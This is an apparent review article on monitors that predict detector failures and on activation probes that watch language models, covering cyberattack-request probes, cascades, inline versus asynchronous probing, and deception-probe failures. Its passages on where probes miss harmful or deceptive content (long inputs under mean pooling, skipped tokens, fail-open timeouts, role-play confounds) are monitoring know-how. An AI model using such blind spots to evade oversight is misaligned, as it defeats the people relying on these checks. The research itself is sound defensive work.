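Monitors trained on a network's labelled mistakes can predict its failures far better than monitors that look for unfamiliar activations. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) tested how well both kinds could predict whether YOLOv8, an object detector, had missed at least one person in each of 2,693 everyday photographs of people. Three novelty detectors that used YOLOv8's features had AUROCs between 0.525 and 0.543, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. A monitor trained on labelled failures reached 0.929.

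That monitor also runs DINO, a general-purpose vision network, on each photograph, and converts YOLOv8's features and DINO's features into a list of 64 numbers each. Training pushes the two lists to point in the same direction when YOLOv8 has found everyone and in different directions when it hasn't, so the angle between them can serve as the score. Running a second large network on every image takes a lot of computation, and most monitors of this kind use only the detector's own activations.

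### The common recipe

Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024) describe the usual method in *Run-time Introspection of 2D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*. An engineer trains the detector on 60% of a collection of labelled driving images and then freezes its weights. She runs it on another 20%, compares its boxes with the annotators' boxes, and marks each frame "error" or "no error". A small network learns to predict these marks from the detector's activations on the same frames. She keeps the last 20% for the final test. On the road, the small network needs only the activations.

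She uses fresh images for the marking because a detector usually makes fewer mistakes on its own training images, and its activations on them may be atypical. Zimmermann and colleagues used the training images and their monitor still did well on new photographs, so YOLOv8 evidently made enough mistakes on its training images for the monitor to learn from.

Errors can be scarce even on fresh images. Two collections appear in most of this work: KITTI, with 7,481 labelled images from drives around Karlsruhe, and BDD, with 100,000 images from the United States. In KITTI, Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues, in *Introspection of 2D Object Detection using Processed Neural Activation Patterns*, count about ten good frames for every error frame. A monitor that never raised an alarm would be right on 91% of such frames. To prevent this, the training program gives each error frame about ten times the weight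 of a good one. It can also reduce the weight of easy frames with the focal loss:

L = −α(1 − q)^γ log q

Here q is the probability that the monitor assigns to the correct mark, α is the weight for that kind of frame, and γ controls how much the factor (1 − q)^γ reduces the contribution of easy frames. With γ = 2, this factor is 0.01 when q = 0.9 and 0.25 when q = 0.5.

### What counts as an error

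The marks determine what the monitor learns, and there are two common ways to assign them. The older one uses average precision, which scores a detector on one class of object. The score is 1 if the detector finds every object of that class and ranks no false box above a true one, and it falls with each missed object. In their 2024 study of camera detectors, Yatbaz and colleagues average this score over two classes, vehicles and people, and mark a frame as an error if the mean is below 0.5.

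Suppose a frame contains six vehicles and one pedestrian, and the detector finds all the vehicles but misses the pedestrian. The vehicle score is 1 and the pedestrian score is 0, so the mean is 0.5 and the frame counts as good. If a frame contains only one distant car and the detector misses it, the mean is 0 and the frame counts as an error. Yatbaz and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point to a KITTI frame that was labelled good although the detector missed a cyclist the car might have hit.

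More recent work, such as *TRIM* and Keser and Knoll's *LFA*, marks a frame as an error if the detector misses any object. This label covers the missed pedestrian in the example, but it treats missing a half-hidden car far down the road as equally serious. *TRIM* reduces the problem by counting only objects in the corridor ahead, and Zimmermann and colleagues by counting only people. Even then, missing one person in a crowd of thirty counts the same as missing the only person in the picture. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest predicting the number of misses instead.

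The studies also differ in what they count as a missed object. *LFA* requires a box of the right class whose overlap with the true box is at least half the total area the two cover. *TRIM* accepts any box of the right class whose centre is within 3 metres, so it can accept a badly placed box that *LFA* would count as a miss.

These choices strongly affect the results. When Yatbaz and colleagues raised the average-precision threshold from 0.4 to 0.7 for YOLOv8, their monitor's AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.64 on KITTI and from 0.86 to 0.75 on BDD. A stricter threshold marks more frames as errors because of small or distant objects, which produce weaker signals in the activations.

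### Pooled statistics

*Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2020) introduced one of the simplest designs. For each channel in the last layer of the detector's backbone, it computes the mean, maximum and standard deviation over all positions. The standard deviation distinguishes a concentrated response from a uniform one. With ResNet-50, this produces 6,144 numbers per frame, which are the input to a small fully connected network.

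They tested it on Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them, and counted frames with low average precision as errors. With the smaller backbone, ResNet-18, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.90 on KITTI and 0.82 on BDD. The mean alone gave 0.88 and 0.80, so the other two statistics added only about 0.02 on each dataset. With ResNet-50, the full monitor's AUROC was 0.85 on KITTI and 0.80 on BDD.

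### Pruned activation maps

Instead of pooling, Yatbaz and colleagues keep the last layer's maps whole and simplify them by setting low activations to zero:

x′ᵢ = xᵢ if xᵢ ≥ F⁻¹(p), and 0 otherwise

F⁻¹(p) is the p-th percentile of the activations for that frame. If the 75th percentile is 3, then activations of 1, 2.5, 3.2 and 8 become 0, 0, 3.2 and 8. A convolutional network, ResNet-18, takes the pruned maps as input and predicts the mark. The idea of pruning comes from novelty detection, where earlier work had found raw activations needlessly complicated. Yatbaz and colleagues also tried rescaling the remaining activations, but pruning alone worked best overall.

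They compared the pruned maps with raw maps and with Rahman and colleagues' pooled statistics. Each cell shows the AUROC, then the missed-error rate. FCOS detects objects in a single pass, without proposing regions first.

| Data | Detector | Pooled statistics | Raw maps | Pruned maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD | FCOS | 0.837, 19.8% | 0.779, 24.4% | 0.810, 10.7% |
| BDD | Faster R-CNN | 0.825, 35.0% | 0.762, 24.1% | 0.768, 16.8% |
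| BDD | YOLOv8 | 0.769, 32.1% | 0.814, 23.2% | 0.818, 32.6% |
| KITTI | FCOS | 0.832, 31.6% | 0.807, 36.7% | 0.841, 49.0% |
| KITTI | Faster R-CNN | 0.840, 43.0% | 0.815, 37.4% | 0.830, 35.5% |
| KITTI | YOLOv8 | 0.901, 20.7% | 0.856, 30.6% | 0.920, 8.3% |

Yatbaz and colleagues emphasise the result for FCOS on BDD, where the pruned maps missed 10.7% of the errors and the pooled statistics missed 19.8%. But the pooled statistics had the higher AUROC, so they separated good frames from bad ones better overall. The pruned maps may have missed fewer errors only because they raised more alarms. The results don't include false-alarm rates, but the AUROC and the share of errors caught set a lower limit on them. If a monitor catches a share R of the errors and has an AUROC of A, its false-alarm rate is at least 1 + R − 2A, provided that its ROC curve is concave. This lower limit is 27% for the pruned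 maps and 13% for the pooled statistics.

The 10.7% also depends on a lucky choice of pruning threshold, the 75th percentile. At the 70th and 80th percentiles, the monitor missed 23% and 24% of the errors, although its AUROC hardly changed. The 75th-percentile figures are the same in the search for the best setting and in the comparison with other monitors, so the comparison probably makes the method look better than it is. The KITTI samples are also small. The percentages for FCOS are consistent with a test set containing only 98 error frames, of which the monitor using pruned maps missed 48 and the one using pooled statistics missed 31.

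Pruning takes much more time and memory than pooling. On a workstation, preparing the pruned maps took 75 milliseconds per frame and reading them took another 3, while the pooled statistics took about 8 in total. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second leaves 33 milliseconds for each, so the pruning step would need a much faster implementation to keep up. The pruned maps also used 78 megabytes of graphics memory, compared with 13 for the pooled statistics.

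### Attention over layers

*LFA* reads all four stages of the ResNet-50 backbone. It averages each channel, converts the four resulting lists to a common length, and passes them to a small transformer layer. That layer learns how much to draw on each stage before a classifier makes the prediction. Keser and Knoll tested it on Faster R-CNN and on DETR, a detector built around transformer layers, with any missed object as the error:

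| Data | Detector | "SF" | Last layer, raw | Last layer, pruned | LFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | DETR | 0.854, 18.1% | 0.891, 6.0% | 0.887, 6.0% | 0.912, 21.0% |
| KITTI | Faster R-CNN | 0.735, 31.3% | 0.793, 19.9% | 0.772, 45.6% | 0.842, 19.9% |
| BDD | DETR | 0.798, 41.9% | 0.774, 33.3% | 0.770, 38.8% | 0.805, 13.2% |
| BDD | Faster R-CNN | 0.701, 16.5% | 0.697, 4.2% | 0.699, 6.8% | 0.716, 3.1% |

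*LFA* has the highest AUROC in every row, though its lead on BDD is only one or two points. With Faster R-CNN on BDD, its missed-error rate is only 3.1%, but its AUROC is 0.716, so by the same lower limit its false-alarm rate is at least 54%.

Attention contributes only part of the gain. When Keser and Knoll weighted all four stages equally, or joined the four lists, the AUROC for Faster R-CNN on KITTI fell from 0.842 to about 0.82, still well above the 0.793 of the last layer alone. The missed-error rate rose from 20% to about 28%. They take this as proof that attention is essential, although a different threshold might have offset part of the increase.

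The baseline called "SF" may not be the same in this table and the previous one. Yatbaz and colleagues use the name for "statistical features", meaning Rahman and colleagues' pooled statistics. Keser and Knoll cite the same work but expand "SF" as "softmax features" and describe a monitor that uses only the detector's confidence scores. Rahman and colleagues' account of their best monitor supports the first description. Keser and Knoll either misdescribed the baseline or tested a different and probably weaker one, so their results don't establish that *LFA* beats pooled statistics. The results in the two tables are also based on different labels.

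Keser and Knoll suggest that incomplete annotation explains some of *LFA*'s false alarms. They show one frame with unlabelled distant vehicles and another with an unlabelled bicycle. But the detector had found these objects, so labelling them would not have made the alarms correct.

### Short sequences

Average precision can jump between two consecutive frames because of a trivial change in viewpoint, so a monitor that evaluates each frame separately may raise needless alarms. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub therefore built a monitor that evaluates ten frames at a time (*Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment*, 2020). It averages the activations in every convolutional layer across channels, which preserves their positions but not which features produced them.

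In eight tests, this monitor detected stretches of low average precision with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.93. A simpler monitor that used averages of the last layer over the same ten frames scored between 0.56 and 0.75. The full monitor took 3.3 milliseconds, compared with 28 for the detector. The published figures aren't entirely consistent. For one test, they show the monitor catching 95.3% of the bad stretches at a false-alarm rate of 5%, but needing a rate of 10.9% to catch 95%.

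*TRIM* monitors a detector that reads laser scans, using pooled statistics from a sequence of frames. For each channel, it computes the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum, and the 5th and 95th percentiles. The best version reads two blocks of the backbone with 384 channels in total, which gives 1,920 numbers per frame. A small convolutional network then processes these numbers for the latest four frames, which span 1.5 seconds. The network takes 0.16 milliseconds to run on an ordinary processor, and computing the statistics adds less than a millisecond on a fast graphics card.

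Yatbaz and colleagues compared this with an otherwise identical monitor that saw only the current frame. Using the sequence raised the AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704 and reduced the false-alarm rate at 95% recall (when the monitor catches 95% of the errors) from 0.818 to 0.759. If 150 of 1,000 frames contained errors, the sequence monitor would catch about 143 of them but also raise false alarms on about 645 of the 850 good frames, compared with about 695 for the single-frame monitor. Only 18% of the sequence monitor's alarms would point to a real error, hardly more than the 15% expected from random alarms.

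A threshold set to catch half of the errors would catch 75 of them and raise about 203 false alarms. A fixed threshold can also behave differently after each training run. Over three runs of *TRIM*, the AUROC varied by only about 0.003, but the share of errors caught at a threshold of 0.5 varied by about ten percentage points.

The monitor can also predict errors in advance. A version of *TRIM* that reads all three measuring points had an AUROC of 0.697 for errors half a second ahead and 0.668 for errors 2.5 seconds ahead, compared with 0.692 for the current frame. Yatbaz and colleagues mention persistent errors as a possible explanation. A pedestrian whom the detector misses now is often still there, and still missed, half a second later, so the monitor may score well without anticipating new errors.

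### Why confidence did worse than chance

The simplest alternative to *TRIM* uses only the detector's confidence. It takes the highest score of any box in the frame and treats a low value as a sign of trouble. This had an AUROC of 0.436, and averaging the score over four frames lowered it to 0.423. Both are below the 0.5 expected from guessing, which means that frames with trouble tended to have higher scores, not lower ones.

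Yatbaz and colleagues think the cause is the number of objects. Suppose the detector has a 5% chance of missing each object and a 30% chance of giving it a score above 0.9. In a frame with ten objects, the chance of at least one miss is 40%, and the chance of at least one score above 0.9 is 97%. A crowded street is therefore more likely to produce both a very confident best box and a missed pedestrian, so the confidence monitor accepts the frames in which a miss is most likely.

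The pattern can reverse with a different label. Rahman and colleagues assumed that crowded scenes cause failures, so they tested the number of boxes as a warning sign for their per-frame monitor. On KITTI, its AUROC was only 0.13 with ResNet-18 and 0.11 with ResNet-50, which means failures were more common in frames with few boxes. Their label was based on average precision, which falls sharply when the detector misses one car out of two and very little when it misses one out of twenty. An alarm for few boxes would have scored 0.87 and 0.89, about as well as the pooled statistics at 0.90 and 0.85. On BDD, it would have scored about 0.63, well below the pooled statistics at 0.80 to 0.82.

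### Early and late layers

Many monitors read the last layer of the backbone because it holds the most abstract features. For laser scans, this seems to be the wrong choice. *TRIM* provides the clearest evidence, since Yatbaz and colleagues trained a separate monitor for every combination of three measuring points:

| Activations used | AUROC | False-alarm rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Early block | 0.661 | 0.838 |
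| Middle block | 0.694 | 0.805 |
| Late stage | 0.637 | 0.898 |
| Early and middle | 0.704 | 0.759 |
| All three | 0.692 | 0.827 |

Adding the late stage to the other two made the monitor worse. This agrees with an earlier paper, *Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues, 2024), which found that using earlier layers improved error detection for two laser-based detectors but required more computation.

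One reason is resolution. A laser scan is mostly empty space, and a distant pedestrian may show up as only a few points. Each time the network shrinks its maps, those points are less likely to stay distinct. In the 2024 work, far fewer than 1% of the activations in the last layer were above zero, so pruning would have changed almost nothing.

Another likely reason is that late layers hold information the detector has already filtered for relevance. If the network has classified a faint group of points as background, its late activations may look just like those for an empty road, while the earlier ones still contain the points. A monitor can detect an overlooked object only if the layer it takes as input retains some trace of the object or of the difficult conditions around it.

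Camera images are denser, and the best layer varies. *LFA* gave its largest attention share to the second of the four stages on KITTI (0.50) and to the third on BDD (0.67). The first stage received almost no attention on either dataset. Keser and Knoll suggest that BDD's greater variety of weather and light favours deeper layers, which respond less to a scene's appearance. However, attention shares are weak evidence of a layer's importance. Training separate monitors on different layers, as Yatbaz and colleagues did for *TRIM*, is a better test.

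### Moving to a new place

All the results above for pruned maps and *LFA* come from monitors trained and tested on the same dataset. In their 2024 study of camera detectors, Yatbaz and colleagues also trained monitors on KITTI and tested them on BDD, and vice versa. The AUROC of the pruned maps dropped from 0.77–0.92 to 0.43–0.64 over six tests, and that of the pooled statistics dropped from 0.77–0.90 to 0.53–0.67.

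The missed-error rates from these tests are misleading on their own. In two of the six tests, the pruned-map monitor missed no errors, but its AUROC was 0.47 in one and 0.50 in the other. It raised an alarm on nearly every frame, so a car using it would hardly be able to drive. The raw-map monitor had the opposite problem when it was trained on BDD and tested on KITTI. It missed more than 99% of the errors with both FCOS and Faster R-CNN, which would leave a car with almost no protection.

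The pooled statistics probably held up a little better because they contain less detail. A convolutional network that reads whole maps can learn patterns specific to one camera, such as where the horizon lies. Yatbaz and colleagues conclude that the features need to be simplified further, though simplifying them too much would hurt performance on familiar roads.

Rahman and colleagues got better results. Their per-frame monitor, trained together with its detector on KITTI, had an AUROC of 0.86 on BDD with ResNet-18 and 0.83 with ResNet-50. When trained on BDD and tested on KITTI, it scored only 0.70 and 0.59. For ten-frame windows, they trained the detector on one dataset and the monitor on another, then tested both on a third, and the AUROC never fell below 0.86. The monitor had thus learned from a detector running on unfamiliar data, which is closer to what happens after a car goes on sale.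 That can't be the whole explanation, because the simpler last-layer monitor was trained the same way and did poorly.

Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor also performed worse on unfamiliar images. Its average AUROC was 0.80 on six kinds of image that included cartoons, tattoos and bad weather, compared with 0.93 on ordinary photographs. When the monitor's threshold was set to reject 5% of the good ordinary photographs, YOLOv8 found 84.5% of the people in the photographs the monitor accepted, up from 64.3% without a monitor. In bad weather, the same threshold raised the figure only from 66.1% to 71.4%.

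Two of the three novelty detectors improved under the same conditions, while the third stayed close to chance. The better of the two rose from an AUROC of 0.54 on ordinary photographs to 0.69 on the unfamiliar ones. On sketches, both were better than the trained monitor at identifying images in which YOLOv8 had found the people. This is a good reason to run both kinds of monitor on the same activations. A monitor trained on past errors is most useful in scenes like those it was trained on. In other scenes, a novelty detector can warn the car not to rely on the absence of an alarm from the trained monitor.

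## Probes that monitor language models while they run

The method for predicting a pedestrian detector's misses also works for language models, but the labels usually mark something other than an error. For example, a company that runs a chatbot wants to know whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack, because an accurate answer would be harmful.

Probes began as a diagnostic tool. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), Alain and Bengio trained linear classifiers on the layers of image networks such as ResNet-50. The probes' errors fell almost steadily with depth, and the probes helped diagnose a faulty skip connection, a link that bypasses layers. By 2026, Google was running probes in the public versions of Gemini, its main language model (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026).

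### From labelled examples to one score

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, built a probe to detect conversations in which a language model's answer could lead to significant harm, such as those about medical treatment. They had GPT-4o invent situations and write user messages for them in varied tones, lengths and languages. GPT-4o also rated each message's stakes, and its confidence in that rating, from 1 to 10. They dropped messages with stakes of 4 to 7 or confidence below 8. They also removed messages that a simple word-counting classifier could sort, because a probe might otherwise learn only to associate words such as "trivial" with low stakes. They prepared the test conversations in a similar way, so the tests contain fewer ambiguous cases than real traffic would.

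They then ran the messages through Meta's Llama-3.3-70B model and recorded its activations at layer 31 of 80. Probes trained at this layer on some of the examples had done well when tested on the rest. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token this layer produces a vector of 8,192 numbers.

A linear probe turns each vector into a score, but the monitor needs one score for the whole conversation. Let hₜ be the vector for token t, n the number of tokens, and w, v and q vectors that the probe learns. The common ways of pooling the scores are:

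Mean: S = (1/n) Σₜ w·hₜ

Maximum: S = maxₜ (w·hₜ)

Attention-weighted: S = Σₜ exp(q·hₜ)(v·hₜ) / Σₜ exp(q·hₜ)

In the attention-weighted version, v scores each token and q determines that token's weight. Another option, the maximum of rolling means, averages the scores within a short sliding window and takes the highest average.

The choice matters most for long texts. Suppose a harmful passage has 20 tokens that score 6 each, and all other tokens score −2. Suppose also that q·h is 5 inside the passage and 0 elsewhere, so a harmful token gets about 148 times the weight of a harmless one. With a threshold of 0, the monitor raises an alarm for any positive score:

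| Length of text | Mean | Attention-weighted | Maximum | Maximum of rolling means (10 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 1.20 | 5.92 | 6 | 6 |
| 10,000 tokens | −1.98 | −0.17 | 6 | 6 |
| 1,000,000 tokens | −2.00 | −1.98 | 6 | 6 |

Averaging over tokens hides a short harmful passage in a long text. Attention weighting keeps the passage detectable in longer texts, but it still fails when the text is long enough, because a million harmless tokens outweigh 20 harmful ones even if each harmful token gets 148 times the weight of a harmless one.

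The maximum has the opposite weakness, because a single stray token can trigger a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scores 6 by chance, a 500-token message triggers a false alarm about 0.05% of the time, and a million-token text does so 63% of the time. A rolling mean offers some protection, since averaging one such token with nine ordinary ones gives only −1.2.

McKenzie and colleagues found that attention-weighted and mean pooling were among the best methods they tested, and that using only the last token did poorly. Their conversations were at most about 4,000 tokens long, so they were unlikely to notice the problem with averaging.

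### What a probe costs and what it catches

A probe reads activations that the model already computes, so the only extra computation is the probe's own arithmetic. McKenzie and colleagues estimate this at about 16,000 operations per token for their attention-weighted probe. A separate monitoring model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations per token, a million times as many. Only someone with access to the activations can use a probe, which usually means the company that runs the model.

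Other ways of reusing activations require a little more computation. In 2025, Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science blog that its best method added one layer's worth of computation. On held-out tests, this method slightly outperformed a separate classifier that added about 25% to the model's computation.

The high-stakes probe had an average AUROC above 0.91 on six collections of conversations unlike its training data, about the same as fine-tuned monitoring models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. But at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes conversations, and the best language model caught 55%. If 100 of 10,000 conversations were high-stakes, that probe would raise 43 correct alarms and 99 false ones. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither kind of monitor should act alone where false alarms directly affect users.

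They also tested the probe on messages they had written by hand. It flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but not the same message without the word "emergency", so the word filter had not removed every shortcut from the training data. Training the probe further on as few as 32 labelled conversations from the setting where it would be used markedly improved its results.

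### The Gemini probes and long inputs

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes read only the user's input, not the model's answer. These requests are hard to identify because a programmer who wants to fix a vulnerability may ask nearly the same question as someone who wants to exploit it.

They trained the probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all of them short, and tested them on inputs of up to about a million tokens. Training on long inputs cost 22 times as much, mainly because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory. They trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data. Choosing a better design helped more, cutting the typical version's error from 6.4% to 2.5%.

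They set the threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates on the validation data. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. False alarms on ordinary requests had the largest weight because attacks are rare in real traffic.

Most of the researchers' designs first pass each token's activations through a small two-layer network. "MultiMax" then scores the tokens with several heads, each with its own scoring vector, and adds up the highest score from each head. The probe they selected for further tests instead computes attention-weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest. They also tried about 2,500 designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, and it independently found pooling by maximum.

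| Monitor | False alarms, short | False alarms, long | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 6.18% |
| Attention-weighted | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 3.53% |
| Attention-weighted in training, MultiMax in use | 1.9% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 0.0% | 21.93% |
| Selected probe (rolling windows) | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
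| AlphaEvolve's final design | 0.1% | 1.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 2.53% |
| Attention-weighted, also trained on long inputs | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, given a detection prompt | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, given a detection prompt | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 2.21% |

The false alarm rates in the table are for ordinary requests. The linear probe with mean pooling missed almost every attack in long inputs, though it caught most of those in short inputs, and attention weighting hardly helped. Pure maximum pooling caught every attack in long inputs but also flagged 44% of harmless long inputs. The rolling windows avoided both failures without any long training examples.

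Other changes in the input remained difficult. The selected probe missed 26% of the attacks that unfolded over several turns of conversation, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%. The probe did better than Gemini on short, harmless security questions, wrongly flagging 7% of them compared with Gemini's 14%.

Kramár and colleagues write that a probe closely related to the selected one outperforms all the language models, but in their own results its weighted error is 2.50%, higher than that of both Flash and Pro. The margins of error are wide, so it is fair to conclude that the best probes come close to these models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

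Google has used these findings to add probes for detecting cyberattacks to Gemini. The error rates above come from test collections, many of them synthetic, so they don't measure error rates on live traffic.

### Passing doubtful cases to a larger model

Probes take little compute but make mistakes, so developers often combine a probe with a more compute-intensive monitor in a cascade. The probe scores every case, and the second monitor checks only some of them. The rule for choosing those cases varies between systems.

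McKenzie and colleagues send the conversations whose probe scores are closest to the median to a second monitor, then average the two monitors' scores. With one fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model as the second monitor, checking 40% of the conversations gave the same AUROC as checking all of them. The rule suits their test data because half of it was high-stakes. In real traffic, nearly every conversation is harmless, so those near the median would be plainly harmless, and the second monitor would check them instead of the conversations that need a second check.

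Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. The system accepts requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash for a decision. In their tests, this gave a lower error than the probe or Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash on every request, although the margins of error overlap. They give the share of requests sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The lower figure fits the reported cost better, unless the requests sent to Flash are unusually short.

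Anthropic's cascade gives every suspicious conversation a second check before blocking it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, designed it to stop Claude, Anthropic's language model, from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe monitors the conversation while Claude writes its answer. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the system runs a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and combines the two scores (before conversion to probabilities) as follows:

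z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

A probe that scores an answer while it is still growing is harder to train, because the labels apply to whole conversations. Suppose two conversations start with the same harmless chemistry question and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probability of harm for the shared opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over 16 tokens, which smooths out stray peaks, and weight the training error at each position t by

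wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

where z̄ₜ is the smoothed score and τ is a constant, set to 1. If the smoothed scores at three positions are −3, −2 and 4, the last position gets 99.7% of the weight. In a harmful conversation, the probe can then give the opening a low score at almost no penalty. In a harmless one, the same weighting heavily penalises any confident false alarm. Using both changes worked better than using either one alone. The probe also performed best with activations from every layer, whereas Kramár and colleagues used only one from the middle of the model.

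On recorded conversations, the probe's scores correlated less closely with the classifier's than the scores of two separate classifiers did with each other. The probe and the classifier therefore tended to make different mistakes, which explains why combining them helped. The probe by itself stopped harmful answers almost as well as the Haiku classifier but flagged more harmless scientific requests, so it benefits from a second check.

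Cunningham and colleagues ran the cascade for a month as a shadow deployment on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, meaning it scored live conversations without controlling what users saw. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%, which it would have refused if it had controlled the responses.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for a wider audience, describes the 0.05% as the rate of refusals of harmless queries, an 87% drop from the first version's 0.38%. In the paper, 0.05% is the share of all queries flagged, so some of those flags may have been correct. The paper's re-creation of the earlier design flagged only 0.073%, and a cascade without a probe flagged 0.036%. The probe's main benefit was to cut computation to about an eighth of that of the earlier cascade. Anthropic puts the extra computation at roughly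 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the first version.

Neither company's monitor fully resists deliberate evasion. Kramár and colleagues say that theirs does little against attackers who adapt to it, and testers found one serious weakness in Anthropic's system in about 1,700 hours.

### Stopping the answer or only recording it

Developers must decide whether a model should wait for a probe's result. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents a software library that offers both options. An inline probe runs before the model produces the next token and can stop the answer, but any delay in the probe also delays the user. An asynchronous probe takes copies of the activations from a queue and runs alongside the model. It may flag a problem only after the user has read the answer, so it is better suited to logging and later review than to blocking.

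An asynchronous probe that is slower than the model eventually fills its queue. Khatri tested one that took 100 milliseconds per token, about twice as long as the model. When the library discarded activations that didn't fit in the queue, the model kept its normal speed, but the probe processed only about half of all activations. When the library made the model wait instead, the probe processed everything, but the model's output speed fell by 53%. A monitor that skips half the tokens could miss a short harmful passage, so the operator should record how many it skips.

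An inline probe can also crash or exceed its time limit, and the operator has to decide in advance how the system will respond. It can fail open, meaning the model continues without the check, or fail closed, meaning the answer stops. If the probe times out on one request in a thousand and the service handles a million requests a day, failing open leaves 1,000 answers a day unchecked, while failing closed cuts off 1,000 answers, nearly all of them harmless. Khatri recommends failing open for monitors of quality, and failing closed where an unchecked answer would be worse than an incomplete one.

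Repeated timeouts would slow down every request, so the library includes a circuit breaker. After five consecutive failures, it logs a warning and switches the probe to the default mode, which has no time limit. The choice between failing open and failing closed is a setting of the time-limited mode, so an operator who relies on failing closed should test what the system does after the switch.

Commercial servers make it harder to read the right activations because, to save time, they process tokens from many users together in one large table, and each user's rows change at every step. The library has to match rows to users each time, or a probe might stop the wrong person's answer. In vLLM, a widely used server program, a stopped request still produces at least one more token, and waiting for one user's probe delays everyone in the same batch.

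For some models, vLLM postpones one of the additions that make up a layer's output, so a simple hook copies a different vector from the one the probe was trained on. The probe then returns a meaningless score with no error message. Khatri checks for this by running the same small models in vLLM and in a standard research library and comparing the activations token by token.

Khatri measured speed on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, running on a laptop processor. Eight inline probes, each a small two-layer network, took 1.28 milliseconds per token, or 2.7% of the time the model needed. The model runs much faster on the graphics processors that commercial services use, so the probes' share of the time would be larger there.

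### Deception probes

Deception is an attractive target for probes because a deceptive answer can look just like an honest one, whereas a user's request for help with a cyberattack is visible in the text. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones. The probes were more than 90% accurate on models trained to reason step by step, 70% to 80% accurate on ordinary models with more than 7 billion parameters, and no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion.

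Such results may not carry over to other kinds of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied a common probe design on Gemma 2 9B. To train the probe, a developer gives the model the same factual statement twice, once with an instruction to act as an honest person and once as a deceptive one. The probe learns to distinguish the two cases using the model's activations. The developer excludes the last five tokens of the statement from the probe's training data, so the probe can't simply learn whether the statement is true.

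On ten test sets, this probe's AUROC averaged 0.689 and ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. It was nearly perfect when the model had been explicitly told to lie. It scored worst, below chance, on questions where the model knew the facts but was under pressure to misstate them. Natarajan and colleagues then tried dozens of other wordings for the pair of instructions. The best single wording raised the average to 0.721. Choosing the best wording for each test set raised it to 0.797, but that choice used the test results, so 0.797 is an upper limit.

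Probes trained on examples from the same test set scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. The activations therefore differ between honest and deceptive answers in each set, but a probe trained on one kind of deception may not pick up the difference in another. Natarajan and colleagues recommend that developers decide which kind worries them and train a probe for it. In their own check on synthetic data for 16 kinds of deception, the matching probe ranked among the top three for only eight.

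The original probe also raised false alarms on fiction. In another case, it flagged a truthful answer about the 737 MAX as deceptive when the model was playing a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may respond to answers that don't fit the assigned role rather than to false ones.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found strong support for this suspicion. They gave models a task such as "What is 7 + 6?" with an instruction to put the answer in square brackets, and compared a correct answer in the wrong format, "(13)", with a wrong answer in the right format, "[11]". On Llama-3.3-70B, all but one of the earlier probes had an AUROC below 0.5, so they tended to rate the wrong answer as the more truthful. The exception ranked answers the wrong way round in other tests.

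They also had models play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most of the earlier probes seemed to separate these characters' false statements from an ordinary assistant's true ones, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But only the false statements followed an instruction to play a character, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. When von Klinski and colleagues placed both kinds of statement after the same instruction, the AUROC of a probe that reads the model's activations as it answers "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

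Von Klinski and colleagues got much better results by improving the training data. They trained a probe on simple facts and added examples in which the instructions required a wrong answer, to separate truth from obedience. This probe scored 0.976 on the same statements. It also got a perfect score on the bracket test, which is less surprising because its training data targeted that weakness.

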